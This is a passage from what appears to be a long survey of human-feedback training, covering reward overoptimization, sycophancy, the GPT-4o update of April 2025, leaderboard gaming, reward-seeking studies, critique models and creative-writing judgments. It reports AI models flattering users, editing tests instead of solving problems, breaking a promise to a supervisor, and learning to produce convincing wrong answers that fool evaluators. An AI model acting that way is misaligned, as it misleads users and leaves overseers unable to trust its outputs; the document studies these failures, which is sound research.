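Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and on K, the greatest average log(π/ρ) that the policy may reach:

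gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

If K is too small, the policy can't use everything the reward model has learned, but if K is much larger than log M, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Each additional comparison also adds less. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

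These two studies used another reward model in place of human labelers and treated its scores as correct. The formulas therefore describe only the gap between a reward model and its labelers. They leave out any bias the labelers share, which a reward model would reproduce even if it matched their preferences perfectly.

### Confidence that passes for accuracy

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to be authoritative and persuasive and another to be cautious and uncertain. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked specific errors, and rated assertiveness. The experiment covered 1,500 outputs and about 7,200 sets of ratings. For comparison, the researchers carefully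 checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. They marked more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. These comparisons excluded refusals, which made up 3.5% of ordinary outputs and 24% of cautious ones.

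Assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68. A better answer may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the ratings. The labelers' error counts are stronger evidence, because the researchers could compare them with their own. In a separate test on 900 outputs, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. A labeler giving one overall judgment may therefore put little weight even on the errors that people notice.

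The evidence that preference training makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained on more than a million comparisons, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues called the result preliminary. They proposed precise instructions, worked examples and trained annotators as partial remedies. However, instructions to labelers can also make a model too cautious, as InstructGPT's hedging suggested.

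### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, even when it is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found it in all of them. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, and an assistant discussed it as Plath's even though it could name the right author when asked directly.

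To see whether labelers had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, but truthfulness also helped.

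The team also wrote messages in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared replies that agreed with replies that corrected the user. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored them above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. None of them held the misconception, so the test measured how well they resisted a persuasive falsehood and gives little evidence about whether they liked hearing their own views confirmed.

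Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of three kinds of sycophancy fell. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so prediction training or imitation of human examples had probably contributed.

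As a simple correction, the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation that the reward model scored. The replies it then picked were less sycophantic than those it picked without the request, though a judge that always recognized the truth would have done much better.

Later models still agreed with users' mistaken beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study of seven model families in which simply stating an opinion led models to agree with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. Rates for individual families ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

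Researchers still disagree about how much of this comes from labelers. Agreeing with a user is often right, since many users say things that are true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test of 299 replies, the model's verdicts about inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time. The researchers applied this method to three collections of human choices.

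| Collection | Chosen reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Votes on Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The preference almost disappeared in Community Alignment, a dataset collected from people from five countries to study differences in values. They recommended recruiting broader groups of labelers and checking how often a dataset rewards agreement with false claims before training on it.

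A weak average preference can still have a strong effect after training. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two collections. In WebGPT, a slightly weaker preference for longer answers (55.7%) was followed by answers more than doubling in length. Whether a reward model would exaggerate agreement in the same way depends on how easily it can learn to recognize agreement, which the study did not test.

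### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users soon saw what can happen when approval counts for too much. On April 25, 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first tried to limit the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. Within days it restored an earlier version.

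OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), called the withdrawn model "overly flattering or agreeable". It also said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (copy posted on OpenAI's forum).

In its second, more detailed account of the training, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But together the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

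A thumbs-up comes from the user whose plan or opinion the reply discussed. That user has a personal reason to enjoy flattery, which a paid labeler comparing replies in the same conversation lacks.

According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI had checked the update with automated tests of ability, safety evaluations, hands-on trials by experts, and A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their behavior with everyone else's. OpenAI reported that the automated tests looked good and that users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated and A/B test results more weight than the testers' doubts.

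The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding the fault because they measured time spent with the model and thumbs-up ratings, which partly overlapped with the signal that had caused it. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of a similar overlap in 2019.

OpenAI withdrew the update over safety concerns as well as annoyance, citing risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance on the model and risky behavior. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust the model's personality. OpenAI diagnosed the cause after the fact, and other factors may have contributed. It noted that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. In a later test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training.

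### Votes from the public

Chatbot Arena, a voting site later renamed LMArena and then Arena, turned preference comparisons into a public contest. Its visitors usually vote on replies to their own questions and decide for themselves what counts as better.

Arena voters may be especially forgiving when a model takes their side. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at votes on conversations where a user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points among Anthropic's workers and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The Arena margin was also larger when the stakes for the user were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8 points).

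In 2024, the site's operators began to publish scores adjusted for style. They added measures of length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(rA − rB + γ × difference in style)

Here γ is estimated from the votes and measures how much style affects them. If models with long, heavily formatted replies win mainly for that reason, the style term accounts for the advantage and their scores fall. The adjustment doesn't distinguish padding from detail, so it may also lower the score of a model whose replies are longer because they contain more information. It also doesn't correct for flattery or a confident tone, which are harder to count than headings.

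*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, argued that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. It reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which they could use to train models that appeal to its voters.

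Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 versions, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above its true level. The operators replied that the paper contained errors, that any developer could test models before release, and that they listed scores only for publicly released models. New votes after a release correct a lucky score, but the company keeps what it learned from private tests about the kind of reply voters like.

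### Training to please the grader

A policy can write long or flattering answers simply because training made them more probable, without any representation of the labelers or the reward model. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly, even in situations that training never covered. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could.

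In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such behavior in o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems. The grader the study describes is an automated program that scores code, with no human ranking involved, so the study concerns reinforcement learning in general. They used four versions of o3 from different points in one training run, which included no safety training.

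To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences, the researchers trained each version further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. Asking the model directly would prove little, since it might recognize the question as a test. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. A second set reversed these preferences. A model that follows its grader should switch styles between the two sets.

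The two preferences had to conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one authority, and models sometimes inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so code that followed the grader's style could have been an attempt to help the user.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones, whether it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership or with European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the results changed much less during training.

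Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. After reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, the last version broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as before it read any documents. After reading instead that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The large change therefore came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The earliest version broke its promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second.

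The researchers checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to favor one authority. The method identified that authority in most tests, but a model trained to favor users often appeared to favor the grader. The main finding comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems.

Models trained in an environment that rewarded cheating provide some independent support. Another group, Redwood Research, had rewarded two models for passing software tests, and both learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Before that training, switching the grader's supposed preference between two ways of building a list shifted gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points in how often it used the favored style. Afterward, the shift was 86 points, although the invented documents never mentioned cheating. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose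 from 2 points to 15.

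## When labelers could no longer tell which answer was right, 2021–2026

A labeler who ignores length, discounts flattery and clicks every link can still pick the wrong output, because checking it may take hours or require knowledge the labeler doesn't have. OpenAI's researchers ran into the time problem in 2021, when they moved from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing novels. Their labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, which was too long to spend on a single comparison.

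### A novel in 450-word pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split the task of summarizing a book into many shorter ones. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), and a version of GPT-3 summarized each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the same model to summarize, and the process repeated until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries, and usually needed four levels in all. The model also received its own summaries of the preceding text so it could follow the story.

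At every level, labelers compared summaries with the text the model had just summarized. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of shorter summaries. Reading a 600-token passage took about two and a half minutes, and each comparison took another minute and a half. Labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, so they read it once for three comparisons. The project collected about 100,000 labels. Wu and colleagues estimated that people could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the same number of hours.

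The researchers tested the result on 40 popular books from 2020 that GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, a score some human-written summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

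Splitting the book also hid some mistakes from the labelers. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler working one level up would see a proposal in the text being summarized and have no reason to object when the next summary repeated it. A summary can likewise omit a detail that seems trivial in one chapter but solves the mystery twenty chapters later, because no single passage shows that it matters.

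Errors also accumulated from level to level. Labelers agreed with each other less often when the lower-level summaries they read were less coherent. Training on every level produced no better summaries of whole books than training only on the first part of each book. The last of the large models trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why.

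The project settled whether comparisons beat carefully written examples, a question OpenAI's 2020 work had left open. On opening passages, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries. A comparison also took about a third as long to collect as a written summary.

### Answers with quotations attached

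The evidence for a book summary is in the book, but the evidence for an answer to a factual question could be anywhere. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and had it collect quotations from the pages it visited, then write an answer that cited them. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things like why some words count as "bad".

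Labelers checked whether each claim in an answer was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge. They did not have to establish whether the answer was true, because the researchers thought that asking for independent research would make the task too difficult and subjective. A comparison still took about 10 minutes, and most labelers had a university degree. They rated the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers used only the verdict in training. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other on Reddit summaries.

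Labelers preferred the best WebGPT model's answers over answers that people had written using the same browser 56% of the time. But a source can support a false claim. When someone asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT replied that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's training method rewarded a model for choosing quotations that labelers would find convincing, even if most of the evidence pointed the other way. WebGPT already tended to accept a question's assumptions. The researchers suggested training models to look for evidence on both sides of a claim. They also suspected that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because labelers had trouble spotting subtle inventions.

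### Critiques written by a model

Another way to help labelers is to have a model point out possible errors. The labeler then has to check a specific criticism, which is usually easier than searching for a flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that the kingdom exists inside the video game Minecraft.

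Labelers had to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of texts up to 3,840 tokens long. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's own summaries, and those shown critiques found flaws in 78%.

These figures could just mean that people accept false criticisms from a model. The researchers therefore had some labelers write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden error, and later asked those labelers to judge other people's criticisms. The last row of the table is derived from the researchers' figures.

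| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The critiques helped, but labelers still missed more than half of the planted errors. The share of criticisms that were false alarms barely changed, although their number rose because labelers made more criticisms overall.

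Preference training requires labelers to choose between two outputs, which is a slightly different task. Saunders and colleagues had first tested whether critiques helped with that choice. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth and measured whether critiques brought one person closer to it. Critiques written by people helped, but the benefit from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. The test may have understated the critiques' value, because if all five people overlooked an error, a labeler who noticed it with the model's help was counted as wrong.

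Larger models wrote more useful critiques, even though their summaries were harder to criticize. The models were also better at recognizing a poor summary than at explaining what was wrong with it. A labeler who sees only a model's low score for an answer has nothing specific to check.

### Fifty minutes on a short program

Two years later, OpenAI tested the idea on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to review code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function should open files only if they are inside a folder called "safedir", but ChatGPT's code just checks whether the file's path starts with that folder's name. An attacker can get around this with a folder whose name starts the same way, such as "safedir2". The code is short and looks sensible, so a reader unfamiliar with this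 kind of attack could miss the problem even after studying it closely.

The researchers wanted to know in advance what reviewers should find, so they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, for instance of a particular Python library. Some bugs were also very hard to find.

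Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT had produced by itself. The second group is more realistic but easier for people, since it included only bugs that a labeler had already caught.

The models also reported many more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ordinary ChatGPT, but still often. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review, deleting some comments and occasionally adding their own, were more thorough than contractors working alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

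The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases rated the answer substantially lower. Second labelers who checked "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% substantially lower. The gap overstates how much reading a critique helps, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers, though that selection is itself useful for cleaning up training data.

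McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a new model trained on the assisted judgments wrote better code, because training one would have cost too much. They acknowledged that a critic could introduce its own biases, which all the labelers it helped might then share.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In these projects, people struggled with outputs that were hard to judge to begin with. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's outputs even harder to judge. People judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning, on two tasks where the researchers knew the right answer.

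The first task was reading comprehension. Each evaluator received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about a fifth of the passage in that time, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument and the parts of the text it pointed to. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students.

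In the second task, 10 students with experience in Python had 10 minutes to decide whether a program correctly solved a difficult coding problem. They could run the program and write their own tests.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on judgments by people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers studied how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of between two and three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of each problem's official tests, of which there were 34 on average.

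| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance.

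Before training, the reading model's mistakes were often easy to spot. It might argue for answer A and then conclude that B was right, or support its choice with an irrelevant quotation. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it was better at choosing or inventing evidence that looked relevant. The programming model wrote more tangled code after training, with fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, which were much like the ones the model had trained on. One faulty program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

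The evaluators were as careful after the model's training as before it. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both times. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each of the three cases, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

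In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed all the official tests. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Was three minutes a fair test?

Some real labelers spend more time than these evaluators did, and some spend less. WebGPT's paid labelers took about 10 minutes per comparison, and OpenAI's code reviewers took 50. Wen and colleagues note that anonymous voters on public sites may spend only about a minute. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too high for careful, well-paid labelers and could be too low for the public. The evaluators also had an unusual incentive to be accurate, since they earned $3 for a correct reading judgment and $1.50 for a mistaken one.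 A company can't pay such a bonus when it doesn't know the answer.

Each evaluator also saw only one answer at a time. In a preference comparison, a labeler who sees two outputs contradict each other at least knows that one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't reveal a mistake that both contain.

More time might have helped, but the evidence is mixed. The people whose judgments trained the first reading model had no time limit, and the policy still learned to persuade more than to be right. But the people who later judged its answers did have a limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many it would have fooled without one. The code reviewers' results suggest that even 50 minutes may not be enough for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

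The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward only imitated human judgment. The imitation was fairly good, with a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with only 0.63 between two evaluators. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary preference training can produce this effect, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models.

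Developers often judge their progress by reading a few samples, so convincing mistakes would fool them too. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity instead. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but theirs did little better than guessing.

### What people can still judge

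The code in OpenAI's study was usually short and fit in one file. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines METR's measure, the time horizon, as the time people typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed harder ones as models improved.

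In November 2026, METR reported that models were quickly improving at the skills used in AI research and development, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

Ranking also takes more time when tasks are longer. If reviewing a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, reviewing a one-hour task takes 6 minutes and reviewing a 40-hour task takes 4 hours. Comparing two attempts at the 40-hour task takes 8 hours.

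How long a task takes is only a rough guide to how hard the result is to judge. A week of calculation can produce a number that takes seconds to verify. Even if a model writes better code than a skilled programmer, the programmer may still be able to tell a good program from a bad one.

Anyone who reads carefully can still say which of two emails is more polite, or which summary of a 450-word passage leaves out the main event. These judgments depend on the text in front of the reader, and the amount of text to check doesn't grow as models improve. McAleese and colleagues therefore went too far in 2024 when they concluded that typical people could no longer evaluate language models' output consistently without help.

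Other work needs a specialist to judge it, even when it is short. The flaw in the "safedir" function takes one sentence to explain, but only to someone who knows how file paths work. Nakano and colleagues found that judging an answer that cites no sources often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

Even specialists cannot judge some work, at least in the time that anyone would pay for. A bug in a large program may involve many files, a case that McAleese and colleagues did not test. Judging a summary of a novel takes no special training, but a labeler cannot do it alone in ten minutes. For such work, people need sources, critiques, a task split into smaller pieces, or software that can test the result.

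Some parts of a single reply can be harder to check than others. Any reader can judge whether a reply about a new medicine is clear, but only someone with a pharmacist's knowledge is likely to notice a wrong dose, and even a pharmacist may have to look up a rare drug interaction. An ordinary labeler who gives one overall verdict on two such replies will probably prefer the clearer one.

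## Ranking stories and poems when readers' tastes differ, 2021–2026

Someone with more time or knowledge can prove that a labeler missed an error in a drug dose or a line of code, but not that a labeler was wrong to enjoy a poem. If human judgment of creative writing is inadequate, it must be for other reasons. Readers may overlook qualities that more practiced readers notice, or disagree so much that the average of their choices suits few of them. Some may have no settled opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Even if every choice is reasonable, a model trained on all of them may write much the same story for everybody.

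The 2019 fiction experiments mostly avoided these problems by asking which sentence was happiest or most descriptive. Branwen ran into them almost immediately when ranking whole poems. By 2022, people were asking chat assistants for complete stories and poems, and labelers had to decide which were better.

### Stories that could pass for an amateur's

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to read five short texts each and say whether a person or a machine had written them. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. On stories, their accuracy fell from 62% to 48%. They recognized only 36% of GPT-3's stories as machine-written, yet marked almost half of their answers as definite.

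The human-written stories came from Reddit. All of them began "Once upon a time", and nobody had selected them for quality. The researchers cut every text after the sentence that brought it to 100 words. So the experiment showed that GPT-3 could pass for an amateur writer in texts about a paragraph long.

A person could be bad at guessing who wrote a story but good at choosing the better of two. The workers' explanations are better evidence of how they might rank stories. In a sample of 150, comments about form, such as spelling and tone, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. These clues had helped with weaker models, but GPT-3 rarely made such mistakes.

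After a short lesson of three practice texts with the answers explained, accuracy on stories rose by about 9 percentage points, though the gain was not statistically significant for stories alone.

### Poems that readers liked better than Dickinson's

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) compared ChatGPT's poems with those of famous poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. According to the media release *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, 1,634 people in the first experiment each read ten poems in random order, some by a poet and some by ChatGPT. Participants' guesses about who wrote each poem were slightly worse than chance.

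People who know nothing about a question should do about as well as a coin toss, so to do worse they must share a misleading rule. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked ChatGPT's poems more because they were easier to understand, and that readers assumed the poems they liked were human because they expected to prefer human poetry. They mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

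In a second experiment, which Nature Asia describes, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that people had written the poems, told another that an AI had, and told the third nothing. The group that expected AI poems gave lower ratings than the group that expected human ones on 13 of the qualities, regardless of who had written them. The group with no information preferred ChatGPT's poems.

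PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* points out that ChatGPT had imitated the styles of the poets its work was compared with. That made its poems harder to tell apart from theirs, but it doesn't explain why readers liked the imitations more.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis judged the poems bluntly in the title of his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* thought Porter and Machery's result might be a matter of taste. Porter and Machery measured what non-experts enjoyed, so their result is compatible with Davis's low opinion of the poems.

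### Fourteen questions about a short story

Experts had judged AI fiction much more harshly a year earlier. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight people with backgrounds in creative writing what they looked for in a short story, and turned the answers into 14 yes-or-no questions. Ten other experts, including professors, literary agents and writers, then applied the questions to 48 stories.

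Twelve of the stories had appeared in *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote versions of all twelve from one-sentence plot summaries. Three experts judged each story without knowing where it came from. The table shows how often they answered yes to some of the questions.

| Question | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pacing right? | 94% | 61% | 53% | 8% |
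| Does the ending work? | 92% | 33% | 19% | 8% |
| Is the thinking original? | 92% | 19% | 44% | 3% |
| Are the characters well developed? | 61% | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Is there a meaning below the surface? | 89% | 6% | 11% | 3% |
| Average of all 14 questions | 85% | 30% | 28% | 9% |

After answering the questions, the experts ranked the four versions of each plot by preference. They put the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time.

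Experts agreed only moderately on single questions, with an average kappa of 0.41 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed most about hidden meaning and originality of theme (0.66 for both) and least about coherence and the balance between scene and exposition (0.27). But the total number of questions a story passed was fairly consistent between experts, with a correlation of 0.69, so experts who disagree about parts of a story may still agree on its overall quality.

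The comparison put the models at a disadvantage. Editors at *The New Yorker* publish a tiny fraction of what they receive, while Chakrabarty and colleagues used each model's stories without selecting the best. The models also tended to write less than requested, so the researchers had them expand their stories until the lengths matched, which may have hurt the pacing. The study included no amateur stories or ordinary readers, so it can't show whether ordinary readers would have missed the difference.

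### The same pages before two kinds of reader

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same pairs of texts to 28 writers from leading graduate programs in creative writing and 516 general readers with college degrees. The 28 writers also wrote the human text in each pair, but none of them judged their own work.

Writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. At first GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked only from these instructions. Then the researchers trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author.

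Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. In some comparisons they chose the better-written passage, and in others the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The first two rows are derived from the study's odds ratios.

| How the AI wrote, and what readers judged | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
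| From instructions, quality | 27% | 57% |
| From instructions, style | 29% | 51% |
| After training on the author's books, quality | 58% | 70% |
| After training on the author's books, style | 74% | 80% |

The study's own figures look larger because they divide the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds, or the reverse. For trained writers comparing "style" after the AI was trained on the author's books, the study reports an odds ratio of 8.16. If readers pick the AI passage 74% of the time, its odds of winning are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the human passage's odds are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. The ratio between them is about 8, the square of the ordinary odds. Likewise, the "eight-fold" preference for human quality in the first row means that trained writers picked the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

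General readers barely agreed with one another about quality. Their kappa was 0.08 when the AI worked from instructions, so two of them chose the same passage only about 55% of the time. The trained writers' kappa was 0.41. Collecting more votes would give a more precise estimate of how often general readers chose the AI's passage, which was 57% of the time, but it would not make the other 43% of their choices mistaken.

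The trained writers also tended to reject passages that detection software identified as AI-written, while general readers hardly did. The density of clichés explained 16% of this tendency. Other faults may account for the rest, or the writers may have recognized the passages as AI-written and disliked them for that reason. But the trained writers mostly preferred AI passages to their colleagues' work when the AI had been trained on an author's books. The software flagged only 3% of these passages, compared with 97% of those written from instructions.

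This second result came from imitating chosen books, with no preference comparisons. It suggests that the experts had been reacting to the usual style of chat assistants rather than to a limit on what the models could write. It is weak evidence about longer fiction, since 450 words leave no room for a plot. The human writers were also imitating someone else for $75 a passage, so they may not have produced their best work.

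### When readers split

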